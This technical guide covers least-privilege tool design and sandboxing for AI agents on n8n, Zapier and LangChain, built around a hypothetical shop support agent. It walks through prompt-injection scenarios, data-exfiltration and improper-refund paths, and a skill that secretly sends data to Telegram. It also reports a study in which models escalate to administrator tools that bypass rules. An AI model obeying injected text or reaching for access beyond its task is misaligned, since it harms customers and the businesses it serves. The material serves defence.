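# Least-privilege tool access and sandboxing for AI agents built with n8n, Zapier, LangChain and similar platforms

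## How an agent on an automation platform works and how it is manipulated

Automation platforms such as n8n and Zapier connect online services so that an event in one triggers actions in others. For example, a new order can add a row to a spreadsheet, or a submitted web form can open a support ticket. Both platforms now also let people build agents, and programmers can build them in code with libraries such as LangChain. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. A tool is one operation that the agent may request, such as sending an email or reading a database row. The builder, the person who assembles the agent, decides which tools it gets and which accounts those tools use.

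These choices matter more than in ordinary software because agents read text written by strangers, which can steer the model into requesting actions the builder never wanted. Nobody has found a way to reliably prevent this by training or instructing the model. Careful builders therefore also limit what a manipulated model can do. They give each part of the system only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it (least privilege), and they run code inside a sandbox, a boundary that limits which files, processes, secrets and network addresses the code can reach.

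### One email from start to finish

For example, an online shop might have a customer-support agent that starts a run whenever an email arrives at the support address. The agent has six tools: fetch a web page, look up a customer record, look up orders, send an email, issue a refund, and make any HTTP request. HTTP is the protocol of the web, so the last tool can contact almost any address on the internet.

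In the original design, the model fills in every input: the customer record, the order, the amount of money, the recipient and the address. Both look-ups use the same database login, which can read and change every customer's row. The agent issues refunds with a key from the payment provider and sends emails from the support mailbox. No person reviews an action before it happens. A first working version looks roughly like this when the builder wants to see the agent run.

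A customer emails a shop to say that her teapot arrived cracked and to ask for a refund. The trigger, the component that watches the mailbox, starts a run and passes the email on. Ordinary software could reject the email at this point, for example if the sender is on a blocklist, but the shop has to accept mail from strangers if it wants to hear from its customers.

The platform then assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model processes before it produces its next output. The context holds the system prompt (the builder's standing instructions), descriptions of the six tools, and the email. The builder can keep a customer record out of a reply by ensuring that it never enters the context.

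The model then produces a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular inputs. In this example, the call is for the orders that belong to the customer's address. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The model's training or the system prompt might have prevented the call, but their effect can differ from one run to the next. Next, the platform's software reads the request and finds the matching tool. The original design has no safeguard at this point, but a builder can add a policy check, which is ordinary code that allows or refuses a tool call by fixed rules, or make the call wait for a person's approval.

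If the call goes ahead, the platform attaches the credential, which is the stored key, token or password that the tool uses to log in to the outside service. The model only names the action, so it doesn't need to see the credential. The outside service then checks the request against the credential's scope, meaning the operations and data that the credential permits. This is the last check that can block the call. In its security guidance on agents, Microsoft recommends that outside services re-check roles and scope on every call rather than trust the software that sent it. This is sound advice, but it does little to protect the shop as built, because the payment provider receives a valid key and a refund request and can't see the email.

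The tool's answer goes back into the context, and the model produces its next call, first for a refund and then for an apology by email. The loop ends when the model outputs no further tool call. Each answer adds text to the context, some of which the builder did not write. The customer may have typed the delivery note in the order record, and a stranger wrote the web page linked in her email.

### What the builder still decides

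The shop could have used a fixed workflow that starts when an email arrives, looks up orders for the sender's address, and puts a draft reply in a queue for staff. A malicious email could fill that draft with nonsense, but it could not add a step, because the builder chose all of them. With an agent, the email's text can also affect which steps run.

Security reviewers rely on reading a program to work out what access it needs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has no fixed program to read, because it composes a new one for each task. Their example is an assistant with access to GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The assistant needs write access to one comment box when asked to comment on an issue, but only read access when asked to summarise it. The right permissions therefore change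 with each request, and working them out safely is an open research problem once the agent's context contains untrusted text. A support agent is an easier case because its job is known in advance. Its builder can list most of the access it will need, so fixed limits suit it better than they suit a general assistant.

The platform determines how much of the rest falls to the builder. In n8n, people build a workflow on screen from nodes, which are single steps. According to n8n's *AI Agent* page, the builder connects a chat model and at least one tool to the agent node, and the agent decides which tools to call. Older versions of the node offered several agent types, but n8n deprecated that setting in version 1.82.0, and every agent node now works as a "Tools Agent". This agent implements LangChain's tool-calling interface, according to n8n's *Tools Agent* page. A tool call therefore follows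 much the same path in n8n and LangChain.

Some tools can do much more than others. n8n's *How tools work* lists built-in nodes for particular services and a registry of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common interface. The three tools it describes as especially powerful run another workflow, run custom code, and make HTTP requests. The `$fromAI()` function lets the model supply a tool's inputs, so anyone who can influence the model can also influence any input for which the builder uses this function.

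An organisation that runs n8n on its own servers is responsible for updates, network rules and the protection of stored credentials. On n8n's cloud service, the vendor runs the servers. Zapier exists only as a hosted service, so the builder chooses the apps, actions and accounts but does not control the machines underneath. LangChain is a code library, and an agent's tools may reach whatever the program can reach on the machine where it runs. LangChain's security policy leaves permissions and sandboxing to the developer. In all three cases, only the builder can know that a support agent should never refund more than the price of the order.

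### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose the next email is also about a teapot, but it contains text that makes the model look up a different customer and send her address and order history to the email's sender. This is prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker writes to the model himself, for instance in a chat window. In indirect injection, the text is in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, document or database field.

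This distinction is hard to apply to the support agent, because the person writing to it is both the customer it serves and a stranger. It is safer to classify text by who could have written it. Untrusted content is any text the agent reads that someone other than the builder or the authorised user could have written. For the support agent, that covers the email, the fetched page and parts of the order record.

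Such text already appears on public web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes separate investigations by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Much of what Google found was harmless, such as pranks aimed at AI summaries, but some was meant to steal keys or delete files. Forcepoint found a page with complete payment instructions for agents that can make payments. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious text between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, so the threat from random web pages looks modest for now. That assessment does not cover someone who writes to a particular shop's agent with a specific aim.

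In the teapot case, the agent used its own access to the database on behalf of an attacker who never had any. In computer security, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else is called a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. He had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the file.

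Better judgment by the compiler would have been one remedy. Another is to give the deputy less authority to misuse, which is an older idea. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces it to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder that set out eight design principles for secure systems. Under least privilege, a program holds only the rights its task requires and gives up any extra right as soon as the action that needed it is over. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access, not just the first. The support agent falls far short of these principles, since it can read and alter every customer's record in order to answer one customer about one teapot.

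Under LangChain's policy, developers should assume that a model may use a credential in any way the credential allows. If a database login permits deletion, for example, they should assume that the agent may delete data. This lets a reviewer judge the worst case from a list of tools and scopes, without predicting what the model will do.

### Why the model cannot guard itself

A line in the system prompt telling the agent to ignore instructions in emails may stop clumsy attempts, but it is not a reliable defence. The model receives the system prompt and the email as one stretch of text, and only learned tendencies keep the two apart. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers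 found* (2026). In SQL injection, an older attack, text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent separation that holds with certainty.

The builder also cannot simply forbid the model to act on outside text. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents need to take in new instructions as they work, such as a tool's documentation. Customers' emails also contain requests, and a support agent that ignored them all would be useless.

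Injection filters, usually a second model that screens text for attacks, have the same problem, because a successful injection can read like a dull note about company procedure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences, including special prompts, extra training and filters, by adapting their attacks to each one. They still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, and Anthropic's tests of its own browser agent support this. Improved safeguards around the Claude Opus 4.5 model cut the success rate of attacks from 8.0% to 1.4%.

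Those results are for models from 2025, and models have since become harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on thirteen models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Agents that call tools, as the support agent does, were fooled more often than coding agents or agents that operate a screen. The contestants saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, so an outsider writing to a real shop would probably succeed less often. But an attack usually counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it, so reading the replies is a poor way to catch one.

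Newer models do better still, according to their makers' figures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios. Taken alone, these results make the case for strict limits outside the model look weaker than it did a year ago.

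The most recent measurement suggests the opposite. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), used cooperating AI agents to search for successful injections in 100 invented tool-use scenarios, with up to 320 tries at each. The most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in one each.

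Defending the agent was harder in this test than it would normally be. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs around the Gemini models, and the attacker's goals were harmless, so the models' tendency to refuse harmful actions didn't protect them. In a smaller trial with Google's defences on, a different attacking model and 25 tries, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. The success rate against a deployed agent is probably closer to the smaller trial's on an average day, and closer to the main test's when a capable attacker is determined to get in. The differences between models also matter to builders, who often choose a model by price.

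Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. A low success rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence of safety in another, and an attacker can keep trying to manipulate the support agent by sending it more emails.

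More training does not reliably protect a model either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on researchers who retrained two versions of a small model, each on a different collection of successful attacks. At its worst, the version trained on the larger collection was successfully attacked in 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers attribute this to the larger collection repeating the same few tricks in many wordings. The test was small and covered known weak spots, but it should make buyers wary of vendors who advertise thousands of blocked attacks.

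A robust model reduces the number of attacks that reach a tool call. But a gate that correctly refuses 99% of improper requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to search for, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. A database with a read-only login refuses every write made through that login, whatever the email contained. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, draw the same conclusion in guidance that Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises: "The model is never the control." They want the software that runs the tools to refuse every call that no rule allows.

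### Three adversaries

Even a model that nobody could fool would not stop every attacker, because some bypass the model. It helps to distinguish three types of attacker.

One type of attacker writes content that the agent reads. This attacker needs only the support address or a web page that the agent might fetch, but can do only what the agent's tools and credentials allow. The potential harm depends heavily on how those tools are combined. For example, if an agent can both read private records and send messages out, the attacker could use it to steal the records. Narrow tools, narrow permission scopes and policy checks all limit what the attacker can do.

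Another attacker has stolen a credential, perhaps the payment provider's key from a log file or an exported workflow. She can use it to log in to the provider directly, bypassing the system prompt, the filter and any policy check on the platform. The provider can still limit her through the key's scope, its expiry date and perhaps a rule about which network addresses may use it. How long she keeps access also depends on how fast the shop can revoke the key.

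The last has an account on the platform that can edit workflows. He may be a careless or disgruntled colleague, or an outsider who has taken over a colleague's login. He can delete the policy check, attach a seventh tool, or add a step that uses an existing credential for a new purpose, often without seeing the key itself. Limits inside the workflow don't stop him, because he can rewrite it. Only controls outside the workflow can, such as rules on who may edit what and who may use which credential, and restrictions on what a workflow's code can reach on the server.

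## Listing what the agent can reach and separating dangerous combinations

The harm a manipulated agent can do depends on how its tools combine, so the builder needs to list them before changing anything. Evoke Security, an agent security company, recommends starting with an inventory of the whole workflow. For a small agent, this inventory fits on one page.

The list has a line for each tool and each input that reaches the model without a tool call, such as the email that starts the run or a stored memory of earlier conversations. The builder asks whether each one can bring in untrusted content, read private data, send data out, or change something, such as a stored record or a bank balance.

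The answers should reflect everything a tool can do, not just what the builder attached it for. A tool that fetches web pages can also send data out, because the model writes the address and the site's owner receives it. If a manipulated model adds a customer's phone number to the address, the owner can find the number in the server's log. A tool that runs another workflow can do everything that workflow's steps can do, so the builder has to check those steps too.

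The list for the support agent looks like this:

| Input or tool | Brings in untrusted content | Reads private data | Sends data out | Changes something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fetch a web page | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Look up a customer record | No (assumed) | Yes | No | No |
| Look up orders | No (assumed) | Yes | No | No |
| Send an email | No | No | Yes | No |
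| Issue a refund | No | No | No | Yes |
| Make any HTTP request | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The first three columns cover exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to send data out. Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. When researchers found such leaks in commercial products, the vendors usually blocked the route for sending data out, but no vendor can do that for a combination a builder has assembled from separate parts.

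A single tool package can combine untrusted content, access to private data and a way to send data out. Willison's example is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The server could read public issue reports, which anyone can write, as well as private code, and it could publish proposed changes. It is also easy to overlook that an agent with no email or HTTP tool may still leak data through its replies. Willison counts loading an image and showing a link for someone to click as ways to send data out.

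Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It says that, until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (alter data or settings somewhere) or communicate externally.

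If an agent needs all three properties in the same session, without starting a new one with an empty context, Meta says it should not run on its own. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

The difference matters in practice when an attack steals no data. Suppose an email persuades the support agent to refund an order that arrived undamaged. No private data leaves the shop, so the trifecta does not cover this attack. Willison acknowledges this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and praises Meta for closing it by adding changes of state.

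He also pointed out that the diagram in Meta's version labelled every pair of properties "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter much, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

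Ayzenberg's answer works only if builders count sensitive systems as well as private data under B. The payment provider is a sensitive system, so the refund tool gives the support agent both B and C, and the email it reads adds A. A builder who takes B to mean only private data would approve an agent that reads strangers' emails and issues refunds. A separate inventory column for changes makes this mistake less likely.

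Meta describes three ways to comply with its rule. The shop could accept emails only from trusted senders, but that would shut out most customers. Removing the agent's access to customer data and payments would leave it able to answer only general questions. The third option is to restrict what the agent sends and changes, by limiting the recipients or having a person check each draft. Evoke Security (2025) objects that human approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta also warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute.

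### Counting the paths

A theft path combines one way in for untrusted content, one source of private data and one way out. The support agent has three ways in (the email, a fetched page and the response to an HTTP request), two sources (customer records and orders) and three ways out (the URL of a fetched page, an email and an HTTP request), so it has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 theft paths. In one, an email makes the agent look up another customer's orders and email them to the attacker. In another, text on a fetched page makes it send a customer's record out in an HTTP request.

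Improper refunds need a separate count because they require neither private data nor a way out. Each of the three ways in can lead to one, so there are three refund paths. Payment providers usually return money to the card that paid, so the person who profits will normally be a customer. The HTTP tool can also change things at outside services, but without a credential it can do only what any stranger could.

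The figure of 18 is correct only if customers cannot write to the records. In this shop, the customer may have typed the delivery note. If so, the order look-up is a fourth way in, which gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 theft paths and four refund paths. If customers can also edit the name or address in their customer record, there are five ways in, 30 theft paths and five refund paths. Text that customers write into these records can sit in the database for weeks before the agent reads it, and a filter that screens only incoming emails will miss it.

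Because the numbers are multiplied, the count helps the builder see where a single change would close many paths at once. It does not measure probability or severity, so a leak of one order counts the same as a leak of the whole database.

### How common injections are on the open web

Some input sources are more likely to carry an attack than others, and researchers have begun to measure how often web pages do. For the April 2026 study mentioned earlier, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. It looked for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and then reviewed the results by hand. These checks were needed because most matches in a simple search were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

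Many of the real injections came from site owners. Some wanted AI summaries to include extra context or promote their business, while others wanted to keep agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Only a few injections aimed to steal data.

Google reported only the relative rise in malicious cases, so builders can't tell from its study how rare they are. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed about 81% of these, and the total includes pranks and attempts to protect content as well as attacks.

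The same researchers then tested such text in 5,200 trials with thirteen models that had to summarise web pages. Smaller models obeyed the injected text in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, but in only 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Stripping a page to plain text before the model reads it, which builders may do to save money, could therefore make an injection more effective.

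Both studies probably undercount, since they searched for known phrases in an archive that leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. But even if the true figure were much higher, a randomly chosen page would be unlikely to cause the shop trouble. The email and any page it links to deserve more attention, since the sender may have written both.

### Where the excess comes from

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, security guidance from the OWASP community, names three causes of excessive access that are useful to know before removing any. Excessive functionality means the agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that its job doesn't need. Excessive permissions means a tool's credential allows more than the tool needs. Excessive autonomy means the agent can take high-impact actions without an independent check.

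OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's emails. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The builder could have prevented this with a tool that can only read mail, a credential with read-only scope, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message.

All three causes apply to the support agent. Its HTTP tool can contact almost any address, its database login can change every customer's row, and it issues refunds that nobody reviews. OWASP also warns about tools that developers tried, replaced and forgot to remove, which an inventory should reveal. OWASP's definition of excessive agency includes damage from the model's own errors, so removing the excess helps even a shop that is never attacked.

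Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, while prompt injection stayed first, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity supports the project, so his view is not independent.

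OWASP has a separate list for agents. TrustThink's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (2025) describes this list as extending older security ideas to autonomy, delegation and tool use. The list's entries on tool misuse and on the abuse of identity and privileges overlap with the three causes above. Its entry on insecure communication between agents matters when a builder splits one agent into several.

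### Breaking the paths

The simplest change is to remove a tool. The HTTP tool is both a way in and a way out, so removing it cuts the theft paths from 18 to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The shop loses whatever the builder wanted the tool for, perhaps checking a parcel's status with the carrier, although a narrower tool may be able to do that. Without the page-fetching tool, the agent can't open a link to a photo of the broken teapot, but a member of staff can, or the customer can attach the photo to her email.

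The builder can also move a step from the agent into the fixed workflow. For example, ordinary software could look up the orders that belong to the sender's address before the agent starts, and give the agent only those. The agent would then have no tool for looking up anyone else. If the workflow also sends the reply to that address, the model cannot choose the recipient. An attacker who forges a customer's address then gains little, because the reply goes to the real customer.

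The path count understates this improvement because the private data that still enters the context now belongs to one customer instead of all of them. If the agent can still fetch pages, a malicious page could make it leak that customer's orders through a web address. The restriction also means that a customer who writes from a different email address than the one she ordered with, or someone asking about a gift that a friend bought, will have to wait for a member of staff.

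A bigger change is to split the agent in two. A reading agent reads the email and any linked page, but has no access to records, refunds or outgoing email. It fills in a short form with an order number and a type of request from a fixed list, such as "refund", "delivery" or "other". Ordinary software rejects anything that doesn't fit the form. An acting agent then uses the form to look up the order and write the reply, without seeing the email.

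In Meta's terms, the reading agent lacks B and the acting agent lacks A, so neither has all three properties. No theft path remains as long as the form cannot carry instructions and the records contain no text from customers. If order records include delivery notes, the software must remove the notes before the acting agent sees the records. The attacker can still choose the values on the form, including another customer's order number, so a policy check must confirm that the order belongs to the sender.

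This design reduces usefulness more than the others do. The acting agent doesn't receive the detail that the teapot was a wedding present, and it can't answer a question that the form has no place for. The builder has to predict what customers will ask, maintain two agents, and send everything marked "other" to staff.

Meta describes a related approach that keeps a single agent. The agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. Any injected text stays in the context but can't make the agent send data out. For the support agent, this would work only if the fixed workflow delivered the reply, because the agent couldn't send it.

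Separating the reading agent from the acting agent fails when free text passes between them. Suppose the builder adds a "summary of the customer's problem" to the form because the replies sound stiff. An attacker who has manipulated the reading agent can then control the summary, which the acting agent reads with access to the records and the email tool. If staff need the customer's own words, ordinary software can show them the email without passing it through the acting agent.

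Text can also pass between agents by less obvious routes. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss what several agents can do together. He treats any direct channel between two agents as two-way, because an agent that only hands out tasks still reads the answers. Agents can also influence each other through a shared record if one writes to it and another reads it. In the shop, this would happen if the reading agent saved a note in the customer record and the acting agent read it a week later.

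Parisel's theory is deliberately cautious, and he doesn't claim that every such connection would give an attacker real control. It is still a reason for the builder to repeat the inventory after splitting an agent in two, listing both agents together and adding a line for each form field and stored record they share.

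## Choosing and narrowing the tools

Removing a tool reduces what an agent can do only if none of the remaining tools can do the same thing. If the builder deletes the support agent's order look-up but leaves a tool that runs any database query, the agent can still read everything it could read before.

### Why general tools defeat a short list

A narrow tool performs one operation the builder chose, such as returning one customer's orders, while a general tool does whatever the model writes into it. An HTTP tool with a credential can perform every operation the credential permits. An unrestricted SQL tool runs any SQL command, so it can read every table its login can read. A shell runs commands on the machine itself, so it can usually read files, start programs and contact the web. A code interpreter runs programs the model writes, which can do much the same unless a sandbox stops them.

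Builders mostly attach such tools for one or two ordinary jobs. Each job can have its own tool instead:

| General tool | Job the builder had in mind | Narrow replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Any HTTP request | Check where a parcel is | Ask one carrier about one parcel and return a status from a fixed list |
| Free SQL | Find a customer's recent orders | Run one stored query in which only the customer number varies |
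| Shell | Shrink a photo of a broken teapot | Run one program, with fixed options, on the ticket's attachment |
| Code interpreter | Work out a partial refund | Calculate an amount from an order line and a percentage |

In n8n, the builder can put an operation in a separate workflow and attach that workflow to the agent as a tool. An answer in the forum thread *SQL Tool querys with parameters connected to AI Agent* suggests this for an agent that needs to query a database. The workflow contains the query, and the agent supplies only a few named inputs, such as a date and a time. The workflow must still keep these inputs separate from the SQL command to prevent SQL injection.

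Upgrading the platform doesn't by itself narrow an agent's tools. Version 3.0 of n8n, currently in early access, removes the old SQL Agent mode and the legacy HTTP Request Tool, according to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*. But n8n recommends a Postgres or MySQL tool in place of SQL Agent mode, and the ordinary HTTP Request node still works as a tool. If the model writes the query or the URL, either can be as general as what it replaced.

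### Keeping a general tool as a backup

A builder might attach narrow tools and keep a general one for unusual cases, trusting the model to use it rarely. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether that trust is justified. They gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Any one of these tools could complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because choosing a stronger tool would be reasonable if the weaker ones couldn't complete the task.

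Each model had up to five turns. The first call to a lower-privilege tool always failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call would have succeeded. The higher-privilege tools worked immediately. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a higher-privilege tool while it still had a lower-privilege one to try.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small open-weight models, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a course. The enrolment tool returns a temporary error, and the model switches to an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules.

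The built-in failures probably push these rates above what a builder would see with reliable tools. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 tasks. It switched to one after trying one weaker tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35. The tools were also invented, and newer models may behave better. But real databases drop connections, and none of these tasks involved an attacker. A brief database fault alone could make the support agent switch from its narrow order look-up to a free-form SQL tool.

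The researchers also tested a system prompt that told the model to prefer the weakest sufficient tool and to retry before moving up to a stronger one. This reduced over-privileged choices in three small Qwen models, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce these choices. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In a second model, over-privileged choices fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

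Training aimed at the problem worked better and brought Qwen3-8B down to 27.0% with little loss on general tests. The training tasks had the same design as the test tasks, including the temporary failures, so the gain may be smaller with unfamiliar tools. Most people who build on n8n or Zapier don't train their own models, but they can remove the general tool so that the model can't escalate to it.

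### Deciding who fills in each input

A tool that performs only one operation can still allow too much if the model fills in all its inputs. For example, a tool that only sends email could answer a customer or leak her address, depending on the recipient. For each input, the builder should consider the worst value a manipulated model could supply. If that value would be unacceptable, ordinary software should supply the input instead, either as a constant or from the event that started the run. Where the model needs some choice, the builder can limit it to a short list of permitted values. The model has to write the text of a reply, but it rarely needs to choose whose record to open or where to send the result.

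In n8n, a field that the model fills in contains the `$fromAI()` function. The builder gives it a name for the value and, optionally, a description, a data type and a default. According to n8n's *Use AI for parameters*, these are only hints to the model, not references to existing data. With `$fromAI('email')`, the model looks for an email address in its context, in other tools and in the input data. The function does not fetch the sender's address. In the support agent's recipient field, it would let the model use any address in the customer's email, including one that an attacker put there.

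The data type is also a weak limit. Setting a refund amount's type to "number" keeps out text but still allows an amount a thousand times too large. To keep the model from choosing the recipient, the builder replaces `$fromAI()` with an expression that reads the sender's address from the trigger.

The n8n editor also has a button that lets the model fill in a field. Pressing it overwrites whatever the builder had entered. Pressing the "X" afterwards returns the field to manual editing, but n8n notes that the generated expression stays there, so the model still sets the value until the builder changes or deletes the expression.

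A field can also mix fixed and generated text. n8n's example puts "Generated by AI:" in front of a subject line that the model writes. The builder could likewise fix the address of a carrier's tracking page and let the model fill in only the parcel number. The fixed part must include the whole host name and the slash after it, or the model's text could change the host name. The parcel number also needs a format check, since the model could otherwise add to the path.

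In Zapier Agents, Zapier's tool for creating agents, the builder adds actions one at a time, with separate tabs for actions that find data and actions that change it. Menus control how each action's input fields are filled. The agent chooses the values of required fields unless the builder sets a specific value. For optional fields, the builder can also leave the field empty or have the agent pick from a list. The agent can use any action in its tool list, even one deleted from its written instructions, so the builder has to remove unwanted actions from the list itself.

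Zapier also runs an MCP server that gives outside agents access to its apps. Zapier describes similar options for each field of a tool on this server: the model generates a value, chooses from values the builder has selected, or always uses a fixed one.

LangChain builders make the same decisions in code. A LangChain tool is usually a Python function, and the library sends the model a schema describing what the function does and which inputs the model may supply. The builder can restrict these inputs, for instance by accepting only "refund" or "replacement" as a request type. The builder can also keep some inputs out of the schema. In LangChain 1.x, a function can take an input of type `ToolRuntime`, which the library fills when the tool runs and does not show to the model. If the order look-up gets the customer's number this way, the model cannot supply a different customer's number.

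LangChain code can also offer different tools at different steps. Middleware, which is code that runs around each model call, can remove tools from the list sent to the model. For example, it could include the refund tool only after a look-up has found a delivered order. The program should also block calls to hidden tools, because a tool missing from the model's list may still be registered and able to run.

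### Tools that arrive in packages

MCP servers often offer many more tools than an agent needs. n8n's MCP client node can include all of a server's tools, only selected ones, or all except those the builder names. In LangChain, the builder's code can pick tools by name from the list the server returns.

Selecting tools is safer than excluding them because, under "all" or "all except", any tool the server's operator adds later reaches the agent without anyone reviewing it. Even with a fixed selection, the operator can change a tool's description, inputs or underlying code while keeping the same name. The description goes into the model's context, so a hostile operator could use a new one for prompt injection.

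The builder can save the tool descriptions and schemas at review time and stop the agent if they change. This check misses changes to the server's code that leave the descriptions and schemas the same. If the code is available, the shop can prevent such changes by running a pinned version of the server on its own machines.

An agent using Zapier's MCP server can change its own list of enabled actions. According to Zapier's December 2026 documentation, new servers normally start in agentic mode, one of two modes. In this mode, Zapier enables actions from the apps already connected to the builder's account. If a request needs an action that isn't enabled, the agent "finds and enables it as part of the same request". Some servers also let the agent write a new action in code, with authenticated access to the app, when no existing action fits.

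This is convenient for someone at a keyboard asking about her own calendar, but in an agent that reads strangers' emails, it lets a manipulated model pick its own tools. Such an agent should use managed mode, in which the builder chooses the actions on Zapier's website and the agent cannot enable more. The defaults vary, so the mode is worth checking. A few programs that connect to the server, such as the OpenAI API, start in managed mode on a server of their own but follow the existing mode if the builder adds them to a shared server. After switching modes, the builder has to refresh the connected program's saved tool list.

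Agent skills are another kind of package, combining written instructions with scripts that the agent can run. Public marketplaces offer tens of thousands of them. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that tracks periods of focused work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the machine's network settings and command history.

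The researchers call an action over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. Their program maps a skill's instructions and scripts, generates requests that should trigger each suspicious action, and runs the skill with and without that action. A language model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded. On 200 hand-labelled skills, the program caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100, for an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94.53%.

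Of 68,312 public skills, 6,590 (9.6%) had confirmed over-privileged actions. A manual check of a sample of these findings supported about 94% of them. In 5,092 of these skills, the over-privileged actions appeared only in the written instructions, so a reviewer who read only the scripts would have missed them.

Deleting the excess actions left the skills able to complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, because the same action can be improper for one request and necessary for another. SkillScope instead added conditions so that the actions run only when the user's request calls for them. All 249 tasks then succeeded, and cases of over-privileged action fell from 472 to 54.

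These conditions are largely written instructions that the model has to interpret, and Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes overlooked them among other text. They may suit a general assistant whose owner wants it to do many things, but they are a weak barrier against someone manipulating the model. The support agent has one known job, so it loses much less from deletion.

### Limits set by an administrator

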